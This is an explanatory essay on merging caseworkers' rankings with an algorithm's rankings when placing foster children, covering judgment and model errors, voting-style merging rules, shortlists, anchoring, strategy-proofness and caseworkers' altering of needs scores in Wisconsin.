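The Peruvian experiment tested full replacement, with no way for managers to correct the algorithm's lists. Ferreira and Cermeño León point out that letting managers override the recommendations might produce different results. OEFA also tested a milder use of the algorithm by showing suggested completion dates for some cases. These dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, mostly in cases that managers had assigned. A foster-care agency shouldn't expect the same numbers, but the experiment is a good reason not to take the choice away from staff who know the homes well.

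### Errors of judgment, and whether experience prevents them

A caseworker can also have all the relevant facts and weigh them badly. Suppose she rejects a family because the foster father works nights, overlooking that the foster mother is home all day and has raised two children with the same diagnosis as the child she is placing. The algorithm ranks the family first, using facts that were also in her file.

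If this happens often, placements that caseworkers choose against the algorithm's ranking will fail more often than other placements with the same predicted chance of lasting, and the caseworkers' written reasons will mostly repeat facts the model already has. The agency could then ask caseworkers to compare at least two homes on the same list of points before choosing, and to write down the strongest objection to their favorite. It should also tell caseworkers how their past placements turned out, since a caseworker who has moved to other cases may never hear that a child had to leave.

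Judging a choice requires knowing its outcome, because a choice that looks careless may still work out well. *Matching in foster care*, Foundations' review for the UK, found only five studies that could address how matching affects outcomes such as child wellbeing and the stability of the home, four from the United States and one from Canada.

Highsmith lists inexperience among the reasons people might choose badly. He plans to ask caseworkers in a survey how long they have done the job, so he could compare their experience with their results, but he has no data on this yet.

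To test whether beginners choose homes less well than veterans, a study could follow the same caseworkers as they gain experience, or compare beginners and veterans in an agency that assigns new children to caseworkers in rotation. Without rotation, comparing outcomes could mislead, because supervisors might give beginners the easier children, whose placements may last longer even if the beginners choose less well. Staff turnover figures would not be enough either. High turnover would mean that beginners make many of an agency's placements, but their choices might be no worse than anyone else's.

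The results from Peru don't show whether experienced caseworkers choose better homes either, because the experience that mattered there belonged to the analysts, who correspond to foster parents. Those results are a reason to consider experienced foster parents for children with complex needs. The Dutch practitioners matched children with families as part of their work and still used shortcuts, so time in the job may not be enough to stop caseworkers from using them. Until an agency has tested whether experience improves placement decisions, it could have a senior colleague review difficult placements by both new and experienced caseworkers.

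### Errors of the model

The algorithm can also be wrong because the information it has is outdated or false. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a two-year study of a child-welfare agency where caseworkers often altered scores for children's mental-health needs, because foster parents were scarce and higher scores meant more pay for them. If an algorithm treated such a score as accurate, it might rank ordinary foster families far too low for a child who would do well in one.

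Errors like this tend to affect a whole group of children, whoever their caseworker is. The model might greatly underestimate how often placements last for children with high recorded needs, while its predictions for other children remain accurate. Or its predictions might get worse for everyone after a change in the law. If an agency finds such a pattern, it should stop showing the ranking for the affected children until it has corrected the records or retrained the model. Asking caseworkers to follow the ranking more closely would make the damage worse.

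### Inconsistency

Some disagreements between the two rankings have temporary or random causes. A caseworker might put one home first on Monday and another on Friday, given the same facts, because she is tired or has just had a placement break down. If a developer retrains a random forest on the same data with different random samples, two homes with nearly equal votes may also change places.

An agency can measure how consistent each ranking is by giving caseworkers some old cases again after a few weeks, with the names changed, and by training the model several times. If the rankings change between attempts about as much as the caseworkers' rankings differ from the model's, the agency has little to gain from investigating each disagreement. It could treat homes with nearly equal scores as tied, or ask two caseworkers to rank the homes independently when the choice is close.

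Some differences between caseworkers are systematic. *Towards Professional Decision‐Making* (2026) examined how 297 foster-care workers in Flanders, Lithuania and Latvia responded to children's problem behavior. Facts about the case had the most influence, but five characteristics of the person making the decision also mattered. The study concerned extra support for families, not the choice of a home. If the same thing happens in placement, a caseworker could be consistent and still rank homes differently from a colleague. The agency would see this only if both ranked the homes for the same child.

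### One child or all the children waiting

Each ranking compares homes for one child. When an agency uses a program to place several children together, the program may recommend a home that neither ranking puts first.

Suppose a boy has an 80% chance of staying in Home A if placed there and a 75% chance of staying in Home B. A girl who also needs a placement has a 70% chance in Home A and a 30% chance in Home B. The boy's caseworker and the algorithm both rank Home A first for him. If he goes there and the girl goes to Home B, the expected number of lasting placements is 1.1, compared with 1.45 if they swap. The program therefore recommends Home B for the boy, though his caseworker is right that Home A is slightly better for him.

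Accounts differ on how far staff already make such trade-offs. Highsmith describes a serial dictatorship, in which they make none. Robinson-Cortés talked informally with a handful of social workers and reports that staff in each Los Angeles office worked together to place the children who came in. His model assumes that each office finds the best arrangement for all of those children. Even then, an office can't use homes that another office controls.

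In his simulations, pooling children and homes across all nineteen offices reduced the expected number of placements per child by 8% and the average distance between home and school by 54%. Children in the county lived in an average of 2.1 foster homes before leaving for a permanent one. If the 8% applies to that average, that is about one fewer placement for every six children. Delaying placements so that staff had more children and homes to match helped much less than pooling across offices.

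Disagreements of this kind should be most common on busy days. They should disappear when only one child is waiting, or when the caseworker ranks ways to place all the waiting children instead of homes for her own child. Better predictions can show how much the girl would gain and the boy would lose, but they can't show whether it is fair to give him a worse chance. The agency needs a rule about how much one child can lose for the benefit of others, and someone with the authority to apply it. When the program recommends Home B, the boy's caseworker should be able to see that another child's need is the reason, and how much lower the boy's chance of staying would be there.

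## Rules for merging two rankings for one child

After a caseworker and an algorithm each rank the homes for a child, the agency needs a rule for turning the two rankings into one choice. Different rules can lead to different homes, even with the same two rankings.

Suppose a ten-year-old boy needs a placement and five eligible homes are open. His caseworker ranks them A, B, C, D, E. The algorithm ranks them D, B, A, E, C. Both rank B second but disagree about the position of every other home. The table shows each home's two positions, followed by three ways to combine them.

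| Home | Caseworker's rank | Algorithm's rank | Sum | Better of the two | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

### Removing dominated homes

Both rankings put A above C, so moving the boy from C to A would be what Highsmith calls a unanimous improvement. Both also put A, B and D above E. C and E are therefore dominated, meaning each has at least one unanimous improvement over it.

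A, B and D are undominated. No home is above A on the caseworker's ranking or above D on the algorithm's. A is the only home the caseworker ranks above B, and the algorithm ranks A below B. Highsmith calls undominated homes "unanimous" if both parties also rate them acceptable, which is confusing, because the caseworker and the algorithm rank D very differently.

There is a good case for discarding C and E, because the boy would do better in A if either the caseworker's or the algorithm's ranking is right. Discarding them could still be a mistake if both rankings are wrong about the same thing, for instance because nobody recorded that the foster mother in C used to teach the boy.

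But this filter can keep a bad home, because it never removes either party's first choice. Suppose the caseworker knows that the foster mother in D, the algorithm's first choice, is about to start working nights, but the algorithm's records do not include this. Even if the caseworker ranked D last, the filter would keep it, because the algorithm ranks no home above it. The filter also keeps the caseworker's first choice, however bad it is. If the two rankings were exact opposites, the filter would keep every home.

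An agency also can't judge an algorithm by how many homes the filter removes, because even a random ranking would remove more than half of the five homes on average. With a random ranking, the caseworker's first choice would always stay on the list, her second choice would stay half the time, her third choice a third of the time, and so on, leaving an average of about 2.3 homes (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5).

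The filter doesn't determine which surviving home to use. Highsmith suggests ranking the undominated homes first and the dominated ones after them, keeping the caseworker's order within each group. For the boy, this gives A, B, D, C, E. The rule always selects the caseworker's first choice when that home is available and acceptable to both parties, so the algorithm can affect a single child's placement only when it isn't.

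If the foster parents in A and B both decline, the agency should run the filter again before going to D. No remaining home is then above C on both rankings, so C is no longer dominated, and the caseworker prefers it to D. One of Highsmith's procedures for placing several children updates the rankings this way as homes fill up.

### Adding ranks, best rank and worst rank

Highsmith lists three simple rules for merging the positions. None of them can choose a dominated home, because the home that both rankings place above it has a better sum, a better best rank and a better worst rank.

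The Borda count adds each home's two ranks and picks the home with the lowest total. A and B tie on 4, and D has 5. A poor position on either ranking raises a home's total, which makes it harder for a home to win just because one party likes it. But a very good position on one ranking can make up for a bad one on the other. In a longer list, a home ranked first and sixth, with a total of 7, would beat a home ranked fourth on both, with a total of 8.

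Removing dominated homes can change the Borda result, just as removing ineligible ones can. Without C and E, D moves up from fourth to third on the caseworker's ranking, and A, B and D tie with a rank total of 4 each. An agency that used this rule would have to decide in advance whether to add the ranks before or after removing dominated homes.

The best-rank rule judges each home by the better of its two positions. A and D tie, because each is one party's first choice. The rule is meant to avoid overlooking an outstanding home that only one party ranks highly. For example, an algorithm with no information about foster parents' skills might underrate a couple who are very good with anxious children. With two rankings and one child, however, the rule can only pick the home that both parties put first or leave a tie between two different first choices, because only a first choice can have a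 best rank of 1.

The worst-rank rule scores each home by the worse of its two positions and picks B. *Fallback Bargaining* describes the same rule as a procedure in which both parties start with their first choices and add one more choice at a time until their lists share a home. The boy's caseworker starts with A and the algorithm with D. When each adds a second choice, B is on both lists.

The outcome of fallback bargaining is always undominated and in the middle or higher in both rankings. With five homes, listing the top three from each ranking gives six entries, so at least one home must be on both lists. There may be more than one such home. If the algorithm had ranked B first and A second, both homes would have appeared on both lists in the second step.

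The worst-rank rule protects the boy from a home that one ranking places too high, as long as the other places it low. But he may go to a home that neither ranking puts first. If the algorithm is right about D and the caseworker is wrong, choosing B as a compromise makes him worse off.

Highsmith notes that voting rules often produce ties when there are only two parties. The agency needs to set its tie-break rule in advance, since the rule can decide the outcome. If ties go to the caseworker's preferred home, the boy goes to A under both Borda and best rank. If ties go to the algorithm's preferred home, he goes to B under Borda and D under best rank.

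### Vetoes and minimum standards

A veto lets one party remove a home without the other's agreement. It can therefore remove D, which the filter for dominated homes cannot.

In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight analyze a method that arbitration agencies commonly use to choose an arbitrator for two sides in a dispute, such as a union and an employer. Each side strikes out (*n* − 1)/2 of the *n* candidates, where *n* is odd, and ranks the rest. Together they strike out at most *n* − 1, so at least one candidate always remains. The remaining candidate with the best combined rank is chosen, and a lottery settles any tie.

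With five homes, each party strikes out two. The caseworker removes D and E, and the algorithm removes C and E. That leaves A and B, with the same total as before, so a lottery would choose between them.

If both sides rank honestly, no other home ranks above the winner on both lists, and the winner is no lower than the middle of either one. De Clippel and colleagues call the second condition a minimal satisfaction test. Homes A and B pass, while D fails because the caseworker ranks it fourth. An agency could apply that standard directly and then let the caseworker choose among the homes that pass.

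The veto would protect the boy if the caseworker is right about the night shifts. But if she has confused D's foster mother with someone else, she removes the home where he may have the best chance of staying, and the algorithm's ranking can't restore it. The filter for dominated homes would have kept D as an option. A veto protects better against bad homes than the filter does, but it also removes more good ones.

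A standard based on rank also has little to do with how good the homes are. The caseworker has to strike out exactly two of the five, whether all five would suit the boy or only one would.

An absolute standard avoids this. For example, an agency might rule out any home where the predicted chance of persistence is below 30%, or where the caseworker can name a specific fact that makes it unsuitable. Such a standard might rule out every home, so the agency would also need to decide what to do in that case.

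Highsmith's "no placement" entry is a standard of this kind, because a home must rank above it on both lists to be acceptable. The caseworker could use it to remove D, but only by saying that another night in an office would be better for the boy than D. She may still prefer D to an office even if she thinks it is a poor choice while A and B are open, so an honest ranking would leave D on the list.

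### Averaging two scores

Adding ranks treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between fourth and fifth. If the caseworker and the algorithm both give scores, the agency can average the scores instead, which preserves the size of the gaps.

Suppose the caseworker and the algorithm score each home's suitability for the boy on the same ten-point scale. Their errors are unbiased, meaning neither scores homes too high or too low on average. The caseworker's errors have a standard deviation of *σ*<sub>c</sub> = 1.5 points and the algorithm's have *σ*<sub>a</sub> = 1.0, so the algorithm is more accurate. The correlation between their errors is *ρ*, which is high if they tend to overrate the same homes.

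If the caseworker's score has a weight of *w* and the algorithm's has 1 − *w*, the error of the average has the variance:

*V* = *w*²*σ*<sub>c</sub>² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*<sub>a</sub>² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*<sub>c</sub>*σ*<sub>a</sub>

A lower variance means a more accurate score. The algorithm alone has a variance of 1.0, and the caseworker alone has 2.25. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.2, the average has a variance of (2.25 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.96, slightly better than the algorithm. At a correlation of 0.5, it is (2.25 + 1 + 1.5)/4 = 1.19, which is worse. The average and the algorithm are equally accurate at a correlation of 0.25, and above that an agency would do better to use the algorithm's score alone than to weight the two equally.

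Equal weights do badly here because they give too much influence to the less accurate party. To find the best weight, differentiate *V* with respect to *w* and set the result to zero. This gives:

*w*\* = (*σ*<sub>a</sub>² − *ρσ*<sub>c</sub>*σ*<sub>a</sub>) / (*σ*<sub>c</sub>² + *σ*<sub>a</sub>² − 2*ρσ*<sub>c</sub>*σ*<sub>a</sub>)

At a correlation of 0.2, the best weight on the caseworker's score is 0.7/2.65, or about 26%, and the variance falls to 0.82. At 0.5, the best weight is 0.25/1.75, or about 14%, and the variance is 0.96. In both cases the caseworker's score helps even though it is less accurate, because some of its errors cancel out the algorithm's. At a correlation of two-thirds, the best weight reaches zero.

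*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, traces this method to Bates and Granger (1969). It notes that a combination with the best weights never has a larger error variance than the best single forecast. This must be true, since one possible combination puts all the weight on that forecast.

The weight can change where the boy goes. If the agency applies weights to the ranks in the table, as a rough substitute for scores, he goes to D when the caseworker's weight is below one-third, to B when it is between one-third and one-half, and to A when it is above one-half.

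An agency rarely knows the quantities in the formula. Because of the selective labels problem, it can check scores only for the homes where it placed children. To measure the correlation, it would need scores from the caseworker and the algorithm for the same homes, each produced without access to the other's. These quantities would also vary between caseworkers and change whenever a developer retrained the model. Bias also matters when it changes the order of the homes, as it does when a caseworker overrates married couples but not when the caseworker scores every home one point too high.

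Forecasters have found that weights estimated from past data often work no better than equal weights, which they call the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes earlier work showing that the estimates can vary so much that they are often further from the best weights than equal weights are.

It can also take a lot of data to show that one set of weights is better than another. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) ran simulations in which the best weight on one of two forecasts was 25%. A standard test comparing estimated weights with equal ones detected the difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000 observations. Frazier and colleagues found that forecasters can avoid the problem by estimating the models and the weights together. An agency couldn't do this with a caseworker,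 because it can't refit her judgment as it would a model.

A rough weight may be good enough, because the extra variance grows with the square of the error in the weight. In the example, a weight of 25% on the caseworker gives a variance of 0.82 at a correlation of 0.2 and 0.98 at a correlation of 0.5, both lower than the variance of the algorithm alone. But the agency would still have to know that the algorithm was more accurate than the caseworker.

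Early evidence for equal weights comes from business. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) combined managers' judgments with simple statistical models in five forecasting situations. The combination beat both the manager and the model in all five. On average, it raised *R*², the share of variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two alone. They also assessed a simple rule of "50% model + 50% manager".

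The gain from averaging in five business problems is a good reason to try it in child welfare, but not to expect the same gain there. We can't learn from those problems how accurate a caseworker is compared with a placement model, or how often the two make the same mistakes.

### When the parties make the same mistakes

Knowing how accurate the caseworker and the algorithm are may not be enough to choose a rule. In the next example, each predicts whether ten placements will last. Both are calibrated, meaning that 60% of the placements they give a 60% chance do last, as do 20% of those they give a 20% chance. The table shows what happens in two counties.

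| Caseworker's prediction | Algorithm's prediction | Placements | Lasted in County 1 | Lasted in County 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 60% | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each party predicts that a placement will last when it puts the chance of that above 50%. Each party then correctly predicts the outcome of seven of the ten placements in each county. If the agency instead averages the two chances, the average is 40% whenever the parties disagree, so the agency predicts that those placements will fail. It is right in six cases in County 1 and eight in County 2. If it predicts success whenever either party does, it is right in eight cases in County 1 and six in County 2.

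The caseworker looks the same in both counties, and so does the algorithm, but each rule for combining their rankings does better than either alone in one county and worse than both in the other. The agency could tell which rule to use only if it had a record of what happened when the caseworker and the algorithm disagreed.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that combine two parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. They prove that unless such a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will in some situation be less accurate than the less accurate party. This applies to averaging and to following whichever party is more confident. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that a particular agency would lose accuracy by averaging. It also covers only yes-or-no predictions,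 not rankings of several homes.

The one exception is for a party that is completely certain. Since the parties are calibrated, a placement that the caseworker gives a 0% chance will never last, whatever the algorithm predicts. An agency could therefore follow the algorithm and let the caseworker override it only for obvious errors, for instance when D's foster parents have just told her they are moving abroad next week. A caseworker who is 95% sure doesn't qualify, because she may be right in 95% of all such cases and still be wrong in most of the ones where the algorithm disagrees with her.

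Peng and colleagues show that other methods can succeed if the two parties' errors are independent or if someone has data on both parties' predictions and the outcomes. An agency can't count on independent errors when the caseworker and the model use much of the same file, but it can start collecting the data. It would also need that data for deferral, where a rule decides which cases to leave to the caseworker.

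### Letting the caseworker choose from a shortlist

Under a shortlist rule, the algorithm lists its top few homes and the caseworker picks one. The length of the list determines how much influence each ranking has. If the list has one home, the boy goes to D. With two, D and B, his caseworker picks B. With three, she can pick A, her first choice, and adding more homes makes no difference.

A home chosen this way is always undominated. If another home were above it on both rankings, the algorithm would have shortlisted that home too, and the caseworker would have picked it instead.

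Of the two longer shortlists, only the one with three homes also guarantees a home ranked third or better in both rankings, because any three of the five homes must include one of the caseworker's top three. A shortlist of two could consist of her fourth and fifth choices. De Clippel and colleagues propose a shortlist of the same length, (*n* + 1)/2, for choosing arbitrators. One side draws up the shortlist and the other chooses from it.

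A shortlist of fixed length does not reflect how close the algorithm's scores are. If D, B and A have predicted chances of persistence of 72%, 70% and 69%, a shortlist of two leaves out A over a one-point difference that probably means nothing. If the chances are 85%, 60% and 58%, the same shortlist includes a home that scores far below the first choice. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) instead describes a system that offers every option whose score is within a set distance of the best, after adding small random boosts to the other scores. With a limit of five percentage points and no boosts, the caseworker would get D, B and A in the first case and only D in the second.

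The system also learns from experience which limit gives the best results. That would be slow in foster care, because an agency may wait months to find out whether a placement lasts.

### When a shortlist beats either party alone

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, study shortlists mathematically. An algorithm ranks *n* items and shows its top *k* to a human, who must pick one of them. The algorithm's ranking and the human's are both imperfect versions of one correct order. The paper measures success by the chance that the human picks the best item.

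Most of their results use the Mallows model of ranking errors. In this model, the probability of a particular ranking is proportional to *e*<sup>−*φd*</sup>, where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and *φ* is the accuracy of the caseworker or algorithm. Suppose the correct order of three homes is 1, 2, 3. The ranking 2, 1, 3 has one pair in the wrong order, and 3, 2, 1 has three. If *φ* = 1, each additional wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by about 2.7.

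Donahue and colleagues prove that a shortlist of two leads to the best home more often than either party alone if the parties are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent. With three homes and *φ* = 1 for both parties, the formula gives a 66.5% chance of picking the best home for each party alone and 69.3% with a shortlist of two.

The improvement is small because the caseworker corrects some of the algorithm's errors but also overrides some of its correct choices. In 1,000 such decisions, she would choose the best home about 186 times when the algorithm had put it second, and pass it over about 159 times when the algorithm had put it first. She corrects more errors than she introduces because she is more likely to prefer the better of two homes than the worse one.

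The order of the two steps matters when the caseworker and the algorithm are not equally accurate. If the caseworker has *φ* = 1.3 and the algorithm has *φ* = 1, a shortlist of two gives a 74.3% chance of success, almost the same as the caseworker's 74.2% alone. If the accuracies are swapped, the shortlist gives 71.4%, compared with 74.2% for the algorithm alone. More generally, with three homes and a shortlist of two, combining the rankings can improve on the human's choice alone even if the human is moderately more accurate, but when the algorithm is more accurate, combining them improves on the algorithm's choice alone only if its advantage is very slight.

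Donahue and colleagues explain that a fairly accurate algorithm already puts the best item on the shortlist most of the time, so further improvements help less and less. A more accurate human picks the best item more often whenever it is on the shortlist. This suggests the more accurate party should choose last. If an agency had good evidence that its algorithm was much more accurate than its caseworkers, it could have the caseworker pick the shortlist and the algorithm choose from it. The boy's caseworker would offer A and B, or A, B and C, and the algorithm would pick B either way.

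The model leaves out much of what makes foster placements difficult. There may be no single correct order if the caseworker and the algorithm have different goals. The Mallows model assumes errors are random, while a real algorithm may make the same error for every child with high recorded needs. The model also counts the second-best home as a failure, just like the worst one, although the difference could matter greatly to the child. Donahue and colleagues found similar main results in simulations with a different model, in which each party's ranking is based on the items' true values plus random noise.

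### How anchoring can undo the benefit

The shortlist helps in these calculations because the caseworker forms her own view. If she sees that the algorithm ranked D first, she may start from that ranking and adjust it too little, a bias called anchoring.

Donahue and colleagues represent anchoring with a weight between 0, where the human's rankings are centered on the correct order, and 1, where they are centered on the algorithm's order, including its mistakes. They prove that with full anchoring, a shortlist of any length is worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate the human and the algorithm are.

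With three homes, a shortlist of two and *φ* = 1 for both parties, full anchoring reduces the chance of picking the best home to 55.2%, compared with 66.5% for the algorithm alone. A fully anchored caseworker has no independent information to correct the algorithm with, but she still makes random mistakes, so she turns some of its right answers into wrong ones. A caseworker who always accepted the algorithm's first choice would do exactly as well as the algorithm. The model therefore describes people who are swayed by the algorithm but follow it inconsistently, rather than people who simply over-rely on it.

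Partial anchoring does less harm. In simulations with five items and equally accurate parties, a shortlist could still do better than either party alone if the anchoring was fairly weak or the shortlist was short. With stronger anchoring, shorter shortlists worked better, and sometimes the best length was one item.

An agency can reduce anchoring by asking the caseworker to rank all the homes before she sees the algorithm's shortlist, and by listing the shortlisted homes alphabetically without scores. Researchers can use experiments and records of caseworkers' decisions to measure how strongly a score sways them. But even a caseworker who never sees the algorithm's ranking can make the same mistakes if both rely on the same outdated assessment of the child.

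## Can the combined ranking be manipulated?

The rules for combining rankings assume that each caseworker reports her real ranking and that the agency reports the model's real predictions. But a caseworker or the agency might get a result they prefer by misreporting. A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by reporting a false ranking.

Highsmith proves that a procedure that always produces a unanimous matching cannot be strategy-proof. A matching is unanimous if any other assignment that places additional children, or puts additional children in undominated homes, would take a placement or an undominated home away from another child.

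### Leaving homes off the list

His proof uses a boy, a girl and three homes. Both caseworkers rank the homes 1, 2, 3, and the algorithm ranks them 3, 1, 2 for both children. Home 2 is dominated because both rankings put Home 1 above it. Homes 1 and 3 are undominated, so a unanimous matching sends one child to each.

Suppose the boy goes to Home 3, his caseworker's last choice. If she had reported that only Home 2 was acceptable, no other home on her list could have dominated it, and the procedure would have had to place him there. If the girl had gone to Home 3 instead, her caseworker could have used the same strategy. Whichever unanimous matching the procedure picks, one caseworker could have gained by lying.

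The boy's caseworker could do even better by ruling out only Home 3. Home 1 would then be the boy's only undominated home, while the girl would still have two, so the procedure would have to send him to Home 1 and her to Home 3. The girl would lose her caseworker's first choice because the boy's caseworker lied.

If both caseworkers rule out Home 3, one child goes to Home 1 and the other to Home 2, as would happen if the agency had no algorithm. If both say only Home 2 is acceptable, one child gets no placement while two homes stay empty.

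These lies lead to placements the caseworker prefers, but the caseworker may be wrong about which home is better. The algorithm ranks Home 3 first for the boy, and if it is right, his caseworker's lie has kept him out of the best home available.

### When lying is obviously worthwhile

In practice, caseworkers rarely know how their colleagues rank homes or what the algorithm predicts for other children. Highsmith therefore applies a second test, from Troyan and Morrill (2019). Under this test, a procedure is obviously manipulable if a caseworker who knows nothing about the other children's rankings can see that some lie has a better worst case, or a better best case, than telling the truth.

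The boy's caseworker can see this easily. If she is honest, he could end up in Home 3. If she rules out Home 3, two homes remain on her list and the girl can take only one of them, so he is sure to get Home 1 or Home 2.

When more children are waiting, a caseworker can cut the homes she likes least from her list until it has as many homes as there are children. As long as the algorithm also finds those homes acceptable, the other children can't fill them all. Highsmith proves that every procedure that guarantees a unanimous matching is obviously manipulable when there are enough homes.

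One of his procedures, serial dictatorship with indifference, avoids the problem when there are no more homes than children. It takes the children in turn and treats all of a child's undominated homes as tied. If there are fewer homes than children, the worst case is that a child comes last and gets nothing, whatever the caseworker reports. If the numbers are equal, the last child gets the one remaining home, unless the caseworker has ruled it out. Lying can't improve the best case either, because an honest caseworker may already get her first choice.

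A caseworker can still gain by lying, but lying becomes risky. Suppose Home 2 closes, leaving Homes 1 and 3 for the two children. If only the boy's caseworker rules out Home 3, the boy gets Home 1. If both caseworkers rule it out, one child spends the night in an office while Home 3 is empty.

### Whether homes outnumber children

The manipulation test depends on how many homes are open and how many children are waiting when the agency runs the procedure. Highsmith says there is almost never a surplus of foster homes, and the national ratio of licensed homes to children in care seems to support him, but that ratio doesn't measure either number.

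Even a county with a severe shortage of homes can have two open homes and only one child waiting on a given day. The child's caseworker could then list only her favorite home and be sure of getting it, if the algorithm also finds it acceptable. Highsmith's simulations of small counties have five to ten children and five to ten homes. If he drew the two numbers independently, with each value equally likely, homes outnumbered children in about 42% of those simulations (15 of the 36 combinations).

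Licensed homes can also stand empty during a shortage. The Imprint's *What happens in the “life” of a foster home* describes a study in which 30% of newly opened homes received no children during the study period. It also reports that Illinois had around 8,000 licensed non-relative homes but was using only 4,054 in June 2018.

But an empty home may not accept the child who needs one. A North Carolina county official told WFAE that workers sometimes made more than 60 calls to place one child (*With nowhere else to go kids needing foster care sleep*, 2023). InvestigateWest reported that children in one state spent nearly 900 nights in hotels in a year, even though the state had 5,070 homes for 4,891 children in licensed foster care. A caseworker who finds only one willing family after 60 calls can't manipulate the ranking by shortening the list, because it has only one family on it. Manipulation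 is a bigger concern for a healthy toddler whom several families would take.

Successful recruitment would make the procedure easier to manipulate. ACF wants "homes waiting on kids, not kids waiting on homes", which is when cutting a list becomes safe. From October 2026 to September 2027, states are competing for $7 million in awards for the highest and most improved ratios of homes to children, according to ACF. In a paper for the Heritage Foundation (2026), ACF's head explains that states can also raise the ratio by safely reducing how many children enter care and how long they stay.

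This is not a reason to recruit fewer homes, since children need the choice. But serial dictatorship with indifference may become easier to manipulate once a shortage eases. An agency that adopts it during a shortage should therefore count open homes and waiting children daily, and review the procedure if homes start to outnumber children regularly.

### Why another rule would not solve the problem

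An agency might try to avoid manipulation by merging the rankings differently. Suppose one child is waiting and three homes are open. The caseworker ranks Home 1 first, Home 2 second and Home 3 third, while the algorithm ranks Home 2 first, Home 1 second and Home 3 third. Under the Borda count, which adds each home's two ranks, Homes 1 and 2 tie at three points.

If ties go to the algorithm's preferred home, the child goes to Home 2. The caseworker can prevent this by reporting the order 1, 3, 2, which raises Home 2's total to four, so Home 1 wins. If ties go to the caseworker's preferred home, the agency can prevent Home 1 from winning in the same way by reporting the order 2, 3, 1.

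Highsmith proves a general version of this result. He builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting. It states that if a voting rule can elect any of three or more candidates, either one voter always decides the result or someone can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. His version has these assumptions:

- There are at least two more homes than children.
- The rule merges the two rankings into one without ties. If both rankings put one home above another, so does the merged ranking, and a home that both accept or both reject keeps that status.
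- The procedure that assigns the homes is efficient and strategy-proof when judged by the merged rankings.
- Irrelevant changes do not affect the assignment. For example, reordering the homes below the one a child receives makes no difference.

He then asks whether the rule can prevent lies that help one child at no other child's expense. He uses the caseworkers' real rankings to judge whether a caseworker's lie helps or harms children, and the algorithm's real rankings to judge the agency's lie. Only rules that follow the caseworker's ranking alone or the algorithm's ranking alone prevent both kinds of lie.

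This is a low standard, because it ignores lies that hurt another child. Highsmith thinks caseworkers would avoid those out of concern for all the children, but they would have less reason to avoid a lie that hurts no one. The theorem does not show how often caseworkers would have the chance to tell such a lie, and it does not apply when there are fewer homes than its first assumption requires.

### How an agency could distort its predictions

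The agency also has reason to lie if its leaders trust the model more than the caseworkers. With the same child and three homes, the rule that ranks undominated homes first and keeps the caseworker's order among them places the child in Home 1, and the caseworker has no reason to lie. But an official who trusts the algorithm's ranking could have the child placed in Home 2 by falsely marking Home 1 as unacceptable.

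The official might not even have to change a prediction. Suppose the model gives Home 1 a 48% chance of persistence and Home 2 a 55% chance, and the agency accepts any home above 30%. Raising the minimum to 50% removes Home 1, and the change would look like an ordinary policy decision. Highsmith warns that caseworkers could not be sure the agency was using its true predictions, which could raise serious legal and ethical concerns.

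### Altered scores in Wisconsin

Highsmith's planned experiment would not test strategic behavior. The closest evidence comes from a needs assessment that caseworkers fill in themselves.

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS) has 104 items, and its designers meant it to help people share information and plan care. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a Wisconsin system in which an algorithm also uses the scores to recommend mental-health services, recommend a level of foster care from 1 to 5, and calculate foster parents' pay. Foster parents receive more for children with higher needs, and caseworkers repeat the assessment every six months, so foster parents who help a child recover can see their pay fall.

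In the study mentioned earlier, in which caseworkers altered scores to raise foster parents' pay, Saxena and Guha observed 80 meetings at a nonprofit agency that works for the state and interviewed 20 of its staff. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena and colleagues, 2021) appears to draw on the same interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Seventeen of the 20 staff readily identified CANS as the "rate-setting tool". One supervisor said foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child would demand the same for the next. Neither paper measures what share of scores staff changed, or by how much.

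Caseworkers can also change the algorithm's ranking if the placement model uses needs scores that they enter, such as CANS scores. Highsmith's theory doesn't cover this, because he assumes that caseworkers can misreport only their own rankings. A caseworker who wants an ordinary foster family for a child could understate the child's needs until the model's ranking matches hers, and the agency would mistake this for agreement between two separate judgments.

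### Self-interest and advocacy

The extra money went to foster parents rather than to caseworkers, but caseworkers did have some personal reasons to change scores. A case manager said staff wanted to produce a good rate and avoid conflict with foster parents, and two data specialists said caseworkers' performance reviews depended partly on finishing the assessments on time.

Other changes were meant to help a particular child, because caseworkers feared that a placement would break down if the foster parents did not get enough money. A staff member described a child who became severely depressed every holiday season, when one foster parent had to quit work to provide full-time care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the child's scores in advance.

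The agency's program director did not think this was gaming. She saw CANS as a policy, and said staff interpret and bend every policy to make it work for people. Her argument is reasonable for the child with holiday depression, because the altered score probably described the child's coming needs better than an accurate record of the past month would have.

Changing a score makes the record false even when staff mean well, and it is harder to justify when they did it because the right kind of placement was full. Some children whom the algorithm would have sent to residential treatment went to group homes or foster homes that could not meet their needs. Children also received therapy they did not need, at public expense, because their scores had been inflated.

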